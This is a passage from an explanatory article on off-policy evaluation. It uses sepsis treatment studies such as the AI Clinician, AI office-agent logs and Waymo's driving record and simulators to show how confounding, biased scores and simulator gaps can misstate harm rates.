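$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q - r - \hat V(s'))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q - \mathbb{E}[r+\hat V(s')\mid s,a])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r+\hat V(s')\mid s,a)\big].$$

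The last term rewards predictions that vary too little. Suppose an agent's first step is equally likely to lead to a safe situation or a dangerous one, where the next step causes harm 10% of the time. The correct predictions are 5% at the start, then 0% in the safe situation or 10% in the dangerous one. Their expected squared errors over the two steps total 0.0475. Predictions of 5%, then 2.5% or 7.5%, get a lower, and therefore better, total of 0.0463, although they understate the risk in the dangerous situation by a quarter.

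Simulators have a similar problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, chose among simulators of a hopping robot that differed in gravity or random noise. A common score is the distance between the real next state and one drawn from the simulator. With squared distances, its average is

$$\text{(difference in means)}^2 + \text{real variance} + \text{simulated variance},$$

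so a simulator with too little randomness scores better than an accurate one. In the tests, this kind of score chose badly when the real environment was noisy. A simulator with too little randomness could also leave out rare harms altogether. Held-out likelihood avoids the problem, but many complex simulators can't calculate the probability of a given next state. Other training measures may not help either. For their language model agents, Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between held-out losses and the accuracy of the final estimates.

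Newer selection methods compare candidates in pairs and average their errors before taking the size of the result, so random errors cancel instead of adding to the score. On the hopping robot, one such method by van der Laan and colleagues had about a quarter of the error of choosing by squared error. They then fitted 60 versions of fitted Q evaluation in each of 220 settings that combined DOPE policies with D4RL logs. Choosing by squared error gave an average error of 0.73 of the range between the worst and best policies' values, and the newer methods reduced it only to about 0.6. Always guessing the midpoint of that range would give an error of at most 0.5, although this requires knowing the range.

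Cross-validation scores each candidate estimator on held-out data. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) objects that estimating an estimator's error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) still uses cross-validation, replacing the true value with an unbiased estimate from held-out data. This method beat earlier selection methods on nine real data sets, but the paper leaves its extension to reinforcement learning to future work.

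That substitute is very noisy when harms are rare. Suppose the office developer chooses between estimates of 0.215% and 0.315%, where 0.315% is correct, by picking the one closer to an importance-weighted estimate from held-out sessions. The developer would choose correctly only about 49% of the time with 1,000 held-out sessions and about 98% of the time with 100,000, but a log that large already gives a good estimate by itself.

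### Average return and harm rates

These benchmarks score estimates of average return, the total reward per episode. If a harm-free office session earns 1 point and a harmful one earns 0, the new agent's true return is 0.99685 and the flawed simulator's estimate is 0.99785. The simulator's bias adds about 0.000001 to Voloshin and colleagues' error measure when the estimate is of average return, and 0.10 when it is of the harm rate. Even an estimator that always predicted no harm would be within 0.32% of the true return.

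Methods that estimate average return well may estimate harm rates badly. Most of the environments Voloshin and colleagues tested had no randomness, which favours hybrid methods, but nearly all the variance in the office log is random. They also found that methods with cumulative weights do worse when rewards are rare.

The closest task in DOPE is a maze in which a four-legged robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. No estimator had a low absolute error on this task. Only importance sampling, which ranked near the bottom on the RL Unplugged tasks, had a correlation consistently above zero.

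A few extreme losses can also dominate the expected cost. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of returns and calculates the average from it. In 400 trials with rewards so extreme that their variance was infinite, all its estimates of the average fell between −0.2 and 0.2, while many from a standard method that minimises squared error fell outside that range.

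## Medical records and unrecorded reasons for treatment

In a benchmark, researchers write the logging policy themselves and know everything it responds to. In a hospital, the logging policy is the combined judgement of doctors and nurses, and a large medical database can contain the decisions of thousands of them. They don't record how likely they were to give a drug, so anyone computing importance weights has to estimate those probabilities from the records. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that the result depends critically on how precise those estimates are.

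Doctors also act on things the record omits, such as how a patient looks or what the family wants. An unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome is called an *unobserved confounder*. No method that uses only the record can correct for one without further assumptions.

### A drug that does nothing

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and 40% of them die, while the other half are mildly ill and 10% die. A drug has no effect on anyone. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, and nobody records severity. For every 1,000 patients:

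| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| What the record shows | 500 | 170 | 500 | 80 |

A policy of never treating would leave the death rate at 25%, since the drug does nothing. The estimators give a different answer:

- *Reweighting.* Half the patients went untreated, so each of them gets a weight of 2 and the treated patients get 0. The 80 deaths become 160, or 16%.
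- *A fitted model.* Of the 500 untreated patients, 80 died, so the model predicts 16% for anyone left untreated.
- *A doubly robust estimate.* This starts from the model's 16% and adds the weighted average gap between predictions and outcomes among untreated patients, which is zero. The estimate stays at 16%.

All three methods make never treating look much safer than the doctors' actual practice. Their agreement isn't evidence that they are right, because they all use the same incomplete record. Double robustness doesn't help, because the model and the weights both describe the record correctly, but the record doesn't show that the untreated patients were mostly mild cases.

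The usual checks also don't reveal the problem. The weights average 1, and the effective sample size is half of the log. With 10,000 patients, the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 17%. The fitted model also reproduces the death rate under the doctors' decisions exactly, because half of 34% plus half of 16% is 25%.

If the hospital had recorded severity, untreated severe patients would get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and untreated mild ones 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted deaths would then add up to 5 × 40 + 1.25 × 40 = 250 per 1,000, the true figure. But no statistical test can confirm that a data set contains every confounder, as *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether it does.

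Analysts can also discard information that the records contain. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster alone to describe a patient's situation, and learned a treatment policy. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

### The AI Clinician

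The best-known test of these methods in medicine concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Intensive care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they differ widely in how much of each they give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used hospital records to learn a policy for both:

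1. They took 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital, divided each stay into four-hour steps, and sorted patients' measurements into 750 states.
2. They divided the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
3. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. The result is a small learned simulator.
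4. They calculated the policy with the highest expected score in that simulator, where survival earns 100 points and death costs 100.
5. They repeated this 500 times on different parts of the data and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit.

Komorowski and colleagues then evaluated the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using weighted importance sampling. The AI policy's median estimated value was 84.5 and the doctors' was 56.9. A value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of at most about 8%, but 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Halving deaths from sepsis by changing the doses of two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, since, as they note, every attempt in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop a new treatment that reduced sepsis deaths had failed.

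Gottesman and colleagues had examined this kind of evaluation a few months earlier, in a paper that three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote. They learned a similar policy from the Boston records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the recommended treatment at every step, so only those patients had any weight in the evaluation. These patients stayed in the data for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

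Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by evaluating a softened policy, which follows the AI's choice 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining actions. But a single disagreement between the AI and the doctors still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal, so most patients barely affect the estimate.

When Gottesman and colleagues compared several policies by weighted importance sampling, never treating anyone seemed to work best. Only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors counted towards that policy's score, and they were relatively healthy. The result comes partly from the problem in the worked example and partly from a lack of coverage. In the example, 100 of the 500 severe patients went untreated, so recording severity would fix the estimate. In intensive care, doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical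 patients, so even a complete record would contain little evidence of what happens when they do. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out off-policy estimates of its own sepsis policy for these reasons.

As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose doses came closest to the AI's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will match the survivors' doses more closely than those of the patients who died.

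### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in most of the AI Clinician's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that importance sampling gives little weight to patients whom the AI would have treated differently. If such a patient is very sick and dies despite correct treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the AI's.

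They also tried to reproduce the study with 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while their version of the AI recommended no treatment.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues reply to Jeter and colleagues. They reasonably object that Jeter and colleagues used a smaller, more selective group of patients and a different model, and that one patient proves little. They agree that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients. But they argue that the AI's score doesn't have the same flaw, because the AI would give vasopressors more often than the doctors did (30% of the time instead of 17%). This is a good answer to the charge that the AI learned to withhold treatment, but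 it doesn't show how much the method overrates a policy between no drugs and the doctors' usual practice.

Their other two arguments are weaker. They ran the doctors' policy in the learned simulator and got a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the actual 22.5%. But the model in the worked example passes the same test and still mispredicts the results of never treating. They also report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action, but this measures coverage for only one decision. Even if doctors chose the recommended action half the time, only about one patient in 8,000 would receive it 13 steps in a row.

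Both groups agreed that the system needed testing on live cases before anyone used it. Komorowski and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready" as a medical device, and cited guidelines on reinforcement learning in healthcare that they had written with Gottesman and others in January 2019. A copy of the trial registration on the website Syfrah describes two studies. The first showed the AI's advice on past cases to off-duty doctors, and the second would run the AI in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The registry entry for the second study, *AI Clinician XP2*, was last updated in February 2023 and lists it as observational, with 64 planned participants and an unknown status. A study of that size can test whether the software works and whether doctors find its advice sensible, but it is too small to test whether the software saves lives.

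### Vasopressin and later sepsis studies

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), examines when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. It learns a rule from 3,608 patients in California and tests it on 10,217 patients in 227 other US hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. The rule scored higher than the doctors' decisions by weighted importance sampling, and patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.81).

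The data left out the source of the infection and how quickly doctors brought it under control. To gauge how much such gaps could matter, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an *E-value*, the strength an unrecorded factor would need in its links to both treatment and death to explain the whole result. For a ratio of risks $R$ greater than 1, it is

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

When deaths are common, researchers usually approximate $R$ by the square root of the odds ratio. Here $R = \sqrt{1/0.81} \approx 1.11$, which gives the published E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor that made both agreement with the rule and survival about 46% more likely could account for the entire benefit. A 27% increase in both would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. For comparison, severe patients in the worked example were four times as likely as mild ones to get the drug and four times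 as likely to die.

The association with survival was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that the benefit is larger than one would expect from randomised trials. In pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the risk of death with the drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. But those trials didn't test the learned rule, and timing may matter.

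Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test their rule on new patients. They call for randomised trials. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes one under way that covers part of the question. In it, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between two strategies in random order. Doctors add vasopressin either when other vasopressors reach a fairly low dose or only when they reach four times that dose. The order doesn't depend on how sick anyone is, so unrecorded severity can't systematically favour either strategy.

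*Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026) reviews studies of giving vasopressors before fluid treatment is complete. Two large randomised trials found no improvement in survival. Studies based on medical records disagreed with each other, which the review attributes mainly to differences in how ill the patients were and in how the studies defined "early".

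A doctor's decision to switch a dying patient to comfort care can badly mislead a learned policy. Doctors withdraw vasopressors when they make this switch, but Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, found no label for it in the Boston data. They trained two models and artificially raised patients' lactate, a sign of worsening shock that calls for more treatment. At moderate to high lactate levels, one model cut treatment by about 15%, while the other increased it by about 10%. The model that cut treatment scored better on fitted Q evaluation, 65.29 against 63.43.

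Komorowski and colleagues had tried to exclude such patients by removing anyone who had received vasopressors, was off them by the end of the data and died within 24 hours. That rule would also remove a patient who died because doctors stopped the drug too soon.

Researchers still cite agreement between estimators as support for their results. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose doses that doctors might choose and a separate model to pick among them. The resulting policy beat an estimate of the doctors' own policy by 0.214 on a doubly robust measure, and it also scored higher under fitted Q evaluation. Staying close to what doctors do helps with coverage, and agreement between the estimators makes some fitting errors less likely. But both estimates use the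 same recorded variables, so both would be wrong if doctors had relied on information that wasn't recorded.

An average can also hide poor results in the cases that matter most. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used weighted importance sampling to evaluate another sepsis model on 6,928 patients. The model scored 2.97 points above the doctors overall, but 1.43 points below them for patients who could reasonably have been given a wide variety of treatments. The 1.43-point shortfall could be due to chance, but the drop relative to other patients was statistically significant.

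### Bounds for hidden causes

An analyst can assume a limit on how much the missing information affects treatment, instead of assuming that the record is complete. Suppose unrecorded facts can multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most $\Lambda$. In the worked example the recorded odds are 1 to 1, so an untreated patient's true chance of going untreated is between $1/(1+\Lambda)$ and $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$. The correct weight is therefore between $1+1/\Lambda$ and $1+\Lambda$.

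Untreated patients who died make up 8% of the log. The estimated death rate is highest if they all have the largest possible weight and lowest if they all have the smallest, with the survivors' weights adjusted so that the average weight is still 1:

$$8\% \times \left(1+\tfrac{1}{\Lambda}\right) \;\le\; \text{death rate if nobody is treated} \;\le\; 8\% \times (1+\Lambda).$$

| Largest effect on the odds, $\Lambda$ | Possible death rate |
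|---|---|
| 1 (nothing hidden) | 16% |
| 1.5 | 13.3% to 20% |
| 2 | 12% to 24% |
| 4 | 10% to 40% |

Severe patients' odds of treatment were actually 4 to 1, so the true $\Lambda$ is 4 and the last row contains the true 25%. An analyst who assumed a $\Lambda$ of 2 would wrongly conclude that never treating is better than what the doctors did. An analyst can't determine $\Lambda$ from the log, but the table shows how strong the hidden influence can be before the conclusion no longer holds, and doctors can judge whether an influence that strong is plausible.

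The range widens quickly as the number of decisions grows. With $\Lambda = 2$, each weight in the example could be up to 1.5 times too small, which compounds to a factor of 58 over ten decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) therefore derives bounds for cases where hidden factors affect mainly one decision. In simulations of sepsis treatment and of therapy for autistic children, these bounds confirmed some conclusions drawn from ordinary estimates and overturned others.

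The assumption suits a single unusual decision, such as a first treatment that an emergency doctor chose before the records began, but not an unrecorded frailty that influences every later choice. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) finds that existing methods give extremely conservative bounds when hidden factors persist. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their method converges to the tightest possible bounds for some persistent factors in very long processes, although the exact value still can't be determined.

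Estimating the bounds adds error. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) estimates a policy's worst-case value in a sepsis simulator for $\Lambda$ of 1, 2 and 4. A larger $\Lambda$ allows more hidden influence, so the worst-case value can't rise as $\Lambda$ increases. One estimator gave values that fell as expected, at 0.546, 0.454 and 0.381. Another gave 0.386, 0.534 and 0.287, and the rise from 0.386 to 0.534 must be an estimation error.

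### Simulated patients

Researchers can check an estimate against a policy's true value if they simulate the patients. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a sepsis simulator with 2,880 patient states and hides some patient information from the estimators, leaving only 1,440 distinguishable states. The new policy's true value was −2.275 and the logging policy's was −1.799, so a method that ranked the new policy higher would be wrong.

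EpiCare, which Hargrave and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates a clinic that treats patients over repeated visits. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) describes how it works. Patients move between disease states, and each treatment changes their chances of moving to another state, going into remission or having an adverse event. The log comes from a standard-of-care policy that uses recent results to update its estimate of how well each treatment works. Hargrave and colleagues found that several evaluation methods common in medical papers performed inadequately even in this simulated clinic.

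Average reward can also hide harm, as EpiCare's scoring shows. According to *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), EpiCare adds 64 points for remission, subtracts 64 for an adverse event, and subtracts a few points for each treatment. Before treatment deductions, a policy with 70% remissions and 10% adverse events therefore scores the same as one with 62% and 2%, although it harms five times as many patients.

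The UVA/Padova simulator models people with type 1 diabetes, who need insulin because their bodies make too little. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026) reports that in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of devices that measure blood sugar and adjust insulin automatically. The simulator has 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. It combines equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin with simulated errors in the sensor and pump.

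This acceptance covers only tests before human trials. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the simulator as a substitute for preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments. *Diabetes Technology* (2012) says a day of automatic insulin control takes less than two seconds to simulate, but warns that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in patients. The simulator helps developers test extreme situations and reject poor designs before anyone wears the device.

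Even an accepted simulator can leave out something basic. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) explains that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal had the same effect on blood sugar at breakfast and at dinner. Real patients' response to insulin varies over the day. A later version added this variation, using measurements from an experiment in which researchers tracked labelled glucose through the body after a meal.

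Because the researchers in that experiment decided what each person ate, a doctor's unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment couldn't distort the measured effect, as they can in a simulator learned from treatment records. An AI developer could similarly run planned experiments on the parts of an agent's environment that can't cause harm, instead of learning everything from past use.

### When an agent's log has the same problem

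An agent's log can be much better than a hospital's records at capturing what influenced a choice. A language model's choice depends only on its input, its settings and random sampling. If the log contains all of the input and settings, no unrecorded fact can influence the choice, even if many affect the outcome. Suppose, as before, that acting at once on an ambiguous request causes harm only when a name matches two contacts. If the old office agent never saw the contact list, it acted at once just as often in dangerous sessions as in safe ones, so its log gives the correct average risk of 4%.

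Human approval can remove this advantage. Suppose a reviewer checks every proposal to act at once, knows the user's contacts and blocks three-quarters of the dangerous ones. Dangerous proposals are 5% of the total and cause harm 80% of the time. Among the actions that go ahead, the chance of harm is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.25 \times 0.8}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.25} \approx 1.0\%.$$

If the log contains only completed actions, every estimator will give a risk of about 1% for acting immediately, instead of 4%. The new office agent's estimated harm rate will be about 0.17%, but its true rate without a reviewer is 0.315%. To estimate the agent's risk with a reviewer, the developer should treat its proposal as the action and the reviewer as part of the environment. The log must then include rejected proposals too.

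It also requires reviewers to respond to the new agent as they did to the old one, and they may not. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 228 physicians to treat complex simulated cases, some with AI advice. When the AI recommended a single treatment, physicians chose one that experts rated optimal 56.3% of the time. That figure would have been 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation, and it was 47.1% for physicians without advice. Some physicians adjusted poor recommendations into better plans instead of accepting or rejecting them. A reviewer who edits an agent's draft does much the same, so the outcome depends on how the reviewer reacts to that draft.

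Context that the agent saw but the log omits causes confounding. Examples include retrieved documents, memories from earlier sessions and a customer's private instructions. Software that sends risky-looking requests to a more cautious model also causes confounding if nobody records how it selects them.

Unrecorded actions are also a problem, for example when a user finishes a task by hand after the agent stops. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) reanalyses 500 intensive care stays with a method that allows for unrecorded treatments. With a standard estimator, the estimated organ failure scores (lower is better) were almost the same for always giving intravenous fluids (66.3) and never giving them (67.2). With the new method they were 62.1 and 68.6, so the treatment appeared to matter only under that method. The true values are unknown.

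The developer can prevent much of this by saving each input in full, along with every proposal and every human decision about it. When two actions are both acceptably safe, the system can also choose between them at random and record the probability of each choice. An agent's developer can collect this randomized data during ordinary use, whereas a hospital would need to run a trial.

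## When a driving simulator counts as safety evidence

In 2013, about one person died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. A self-driving car with the same fatality rate could drive for years without killing anyone, so driving a few million miles without a death is almost no evidence that it is safer than a human driver. Developers therefore also test their software in simulators.

### How many miles would be enough

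Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. If the chance of a death in any one mile is $F$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. Once that falls to 5%, a fleet with no deaths can rule out a rate of $F$ or higher with 95% confidence:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}.$$

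At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

More ambitious goals take much longer:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
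|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show that the rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses the improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection makes little difference to the estimate of 11 billion miles, because that distance would include about 99 deaths, but it matters for a much safer car. For a car with 82% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires only about 150 million miles, which is too short a distance to rule out the human rate even with no deaths. An exact calculation gives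 about 435 million miles.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost as far as the shortest of these distances for deaths. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its published figures imply these approximate counts:

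| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

The human figures come from police records in the same areas, and Waymo raises the injury figure to account for unreported crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is importance weighting applied to places instead of actions. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles then than other cars do, the comparison understates their advantage.

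The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost exactly the company's own figure. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. This reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate but there was little data.

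The researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% of 736 crashes from several companies met that standard, so the 68% depends on the researchers' judgement. It also depends on mileage data that Waymo provided voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, and federal rules don't require them to, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

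### One record, many versions

Waymo's record is strong evidence about the cars that drove those miles, but those cars ran many successive versions of its software. Waymo pools the miles from all versions, and says that splitting them into smaller groups would make the results less certain. The pooled log therefore comes from a mixture of logging policies, and the next release is a new target policy.

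A worse software release would barely change the total. If a release doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles, which would take Waymo's fleet weeks, it would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7. The overall reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82.1% to 81.5%. Examining that release separately would give about a 70% chance of finding a statistically significant increase. If it also doubled the rate of serious crashes, there would still be an 80% chance that none had happened in those miles.

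The pooled reduction has been stable, which is somewhat reassuring. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. But a good average over past releases doesn't rule out a bad release. Waymo says it evaluates every new version against acceptance criteria before release and uses the road data afterwards to check that process. Road data can't directly show the crash rate of a version that hasn't yet driven. Reweighting the log to estimate it would require the action probabilities of both the old and new versions. Luo and colleagues treat driving systems as black boxes for which these probabilities are unavailable, so the estimate has to come from simulation, with or without paired real trials.

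### What happens when the car leaves the recorded path

Most driving simulators start from a scene that a real car recorded. In the simplest test, the driving software receives the recording moment by moment and outputs the path it would take, while the recorded car stays on its original route. The software's mistakes never affect the input it receives next, so this test can't reveal errors that build up. Testing whether the software would crash requires the simulated car to follow the software's decisions, and the car soon reaches positions where the recording no longer matches what it would encounter.

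| Kind of simulator | What it takes from the recording | What goes wrong off the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with fixed traffic | Every movement of other road users | They don't react to the car |
| Replay with reacting traffic | The road and everyone's opening positions | They may react differently from real people |
| Regenerated sensor data | Camera images and laser measurements | The simulator has to invent what the sensors never saw |
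| Generative world model | Often only a short opening | Objects can move wrongly, change or vanish |

*Fixed traffic* produces false crashes. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour) with another car 30 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software brakes for a pedestrian at 3 metres per second squared, but the car in the recording did not brake. In the replay, the following car keeps its recorded speed and hits the braking car after about four and a half seconds. A real driver who braked equally hard after a 1.5-second delay would have stopped 7.5 metres behind it.

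Replaying recorded traffic can also hide crashes. If a cyclist waited because the recorded car was approaching fast, the cyclist will wait in the replay too, even if the new car slows down and a real cyclist might have started to cross.

These errors affect the most common type of crash in Waymo's record. About 88 of its 183 injury crashes were between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. The reduction in these crashes compared with human drivers was 48%, far smaller than for most other types. In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, driverless vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle. A simulator used to estimate Waymo's injury rate therefore has to be particularly good at predicting what the driver behind will do.

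*Reacting traffic* replaces the recorded movements with a model of human drivers, which has its own errors. Suppose new software brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 miles, always with a car close behind, and one following driver in 1,000 is too distracted to stop. That would add one crash per million miles. Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, so this is a large increase even if many of the added crashes injure nobody. A traffic model in which every driver pays attention would predict no added crashes.

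A simulator can also overestimate crash rates. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes with reacting traffic. It estimated one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human average. *TeraSim* presents this as validation of the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but it compares the result with human drivers, not with Autoware's own record on real roads. The high rate could therefore reflect bad planning, unrealistic traffic or both.

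The simulator also gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so the software could not crash by failing to detect one. With *regenerated sensor data*, the software has to detect objects itself. The simulator rebuilds the scene from recorded images and laser measurements, then generates what the sensors would have picked up from the car's new position. If the car stays close to the recorded path, the simulator has little to fill in. If the car moves over a whole lane, it may have a view behind a parked lorry that no camera recorded, and the simulator has to make up what is there. When the software then misidentifies something, the developer can't easily tell whether it would have made the same mistake on the road.

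A *generative world model* predicts the sensor data and the traffic together, as video simulators do for robots. It can continue a scene however far the car strays, and it can create scenes that no car has recorded. But no part of the continuation is tied to a real event. Some robot simulators predict success for grasps that fail in reality, and a driving model trained mostly on uneventful journeys could similarly predict a near miss where a real car would collide.

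### Checking a simulator against the road

The most direct way to check a simulator is to compare real and simulated runs of the same scene. Luo and colleagues, who use such pairs to correct simulators, describe three ways to form them. The simulator can replay the exact drive that produced the real result, run similar scenes from a database, or supply an average for a whole category, such as night driving in a city. An exact replay shows which scenes the simulator gets wrong, but in a category average, errors in different scenes can cancel out.

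In exact replay, the software version that made the recording will usually make similar choices again and stay close to the recorded path, so traffic that only repeats its recorded movements still looks realistic. The same simulator may be much less accurate for the new release the developer wants to evaluate, which might brake earlier or change lanes more often. A fair test of the simulator needs real drives by the new version, including scenes where it behaves differently from the old one. Luo and colleagues add that validation must cover extreme outcomes and known failures as well as estimates of averages.

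Developers also score simulated traffic for realism. In Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest that began in 2023, entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score measures how probable the real continuation was, based on how those versions vary in features such as speed, distance to other road users, collisions and leaving the road. Since Waymo designed the contest and supplies the recordings, the score is a developer's own measure of realism.

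A good score mostly reflects ordinary driving, because most of the recorded driving is ordinary. If one driver in 1,000 runs a red light, a perfect traffic model would include that behaviour in only about 3% of its sets of 32. A model that never included it would score almost as well. Held-out likelihood had the same weakness in the office example. The contest also compares simulated traffic with what people did around the car in the recording, so it doesn't show how they would have reacted if that car had done something else.

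Reconstructed crashes test the rare cases directly. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of the people involved. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The first result is weaker evidence of driving skill, because removing a drunk or speeding driver will often prevent a crash without any skilful driving by the software. The second is a harder test because the other vehicle still creates the danger.

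Both results are Waymo's own, and they cover only part of the risk. Let $h_{\text{human}}$ be the human rate of fatal crashes, $a$ the share of those crashes that the software would avoid, and $b$ the rate of new ones that it would cause where a human would not have crashed. The software's rate is then

$$h_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,h_{\text{human}} + b.$$

Reconstructions give an estimate of $a$ but no information about $b$. Suppose human drivers have 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and the software avoids 90% of them. The software would still be more dangerous than a human driver if it caused more than 0.98 new fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes makes a rate that high unlikely for the versions already on the road, but a developer with only reconstructions couldn't rule it out.

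### What regulators require of virtual tests

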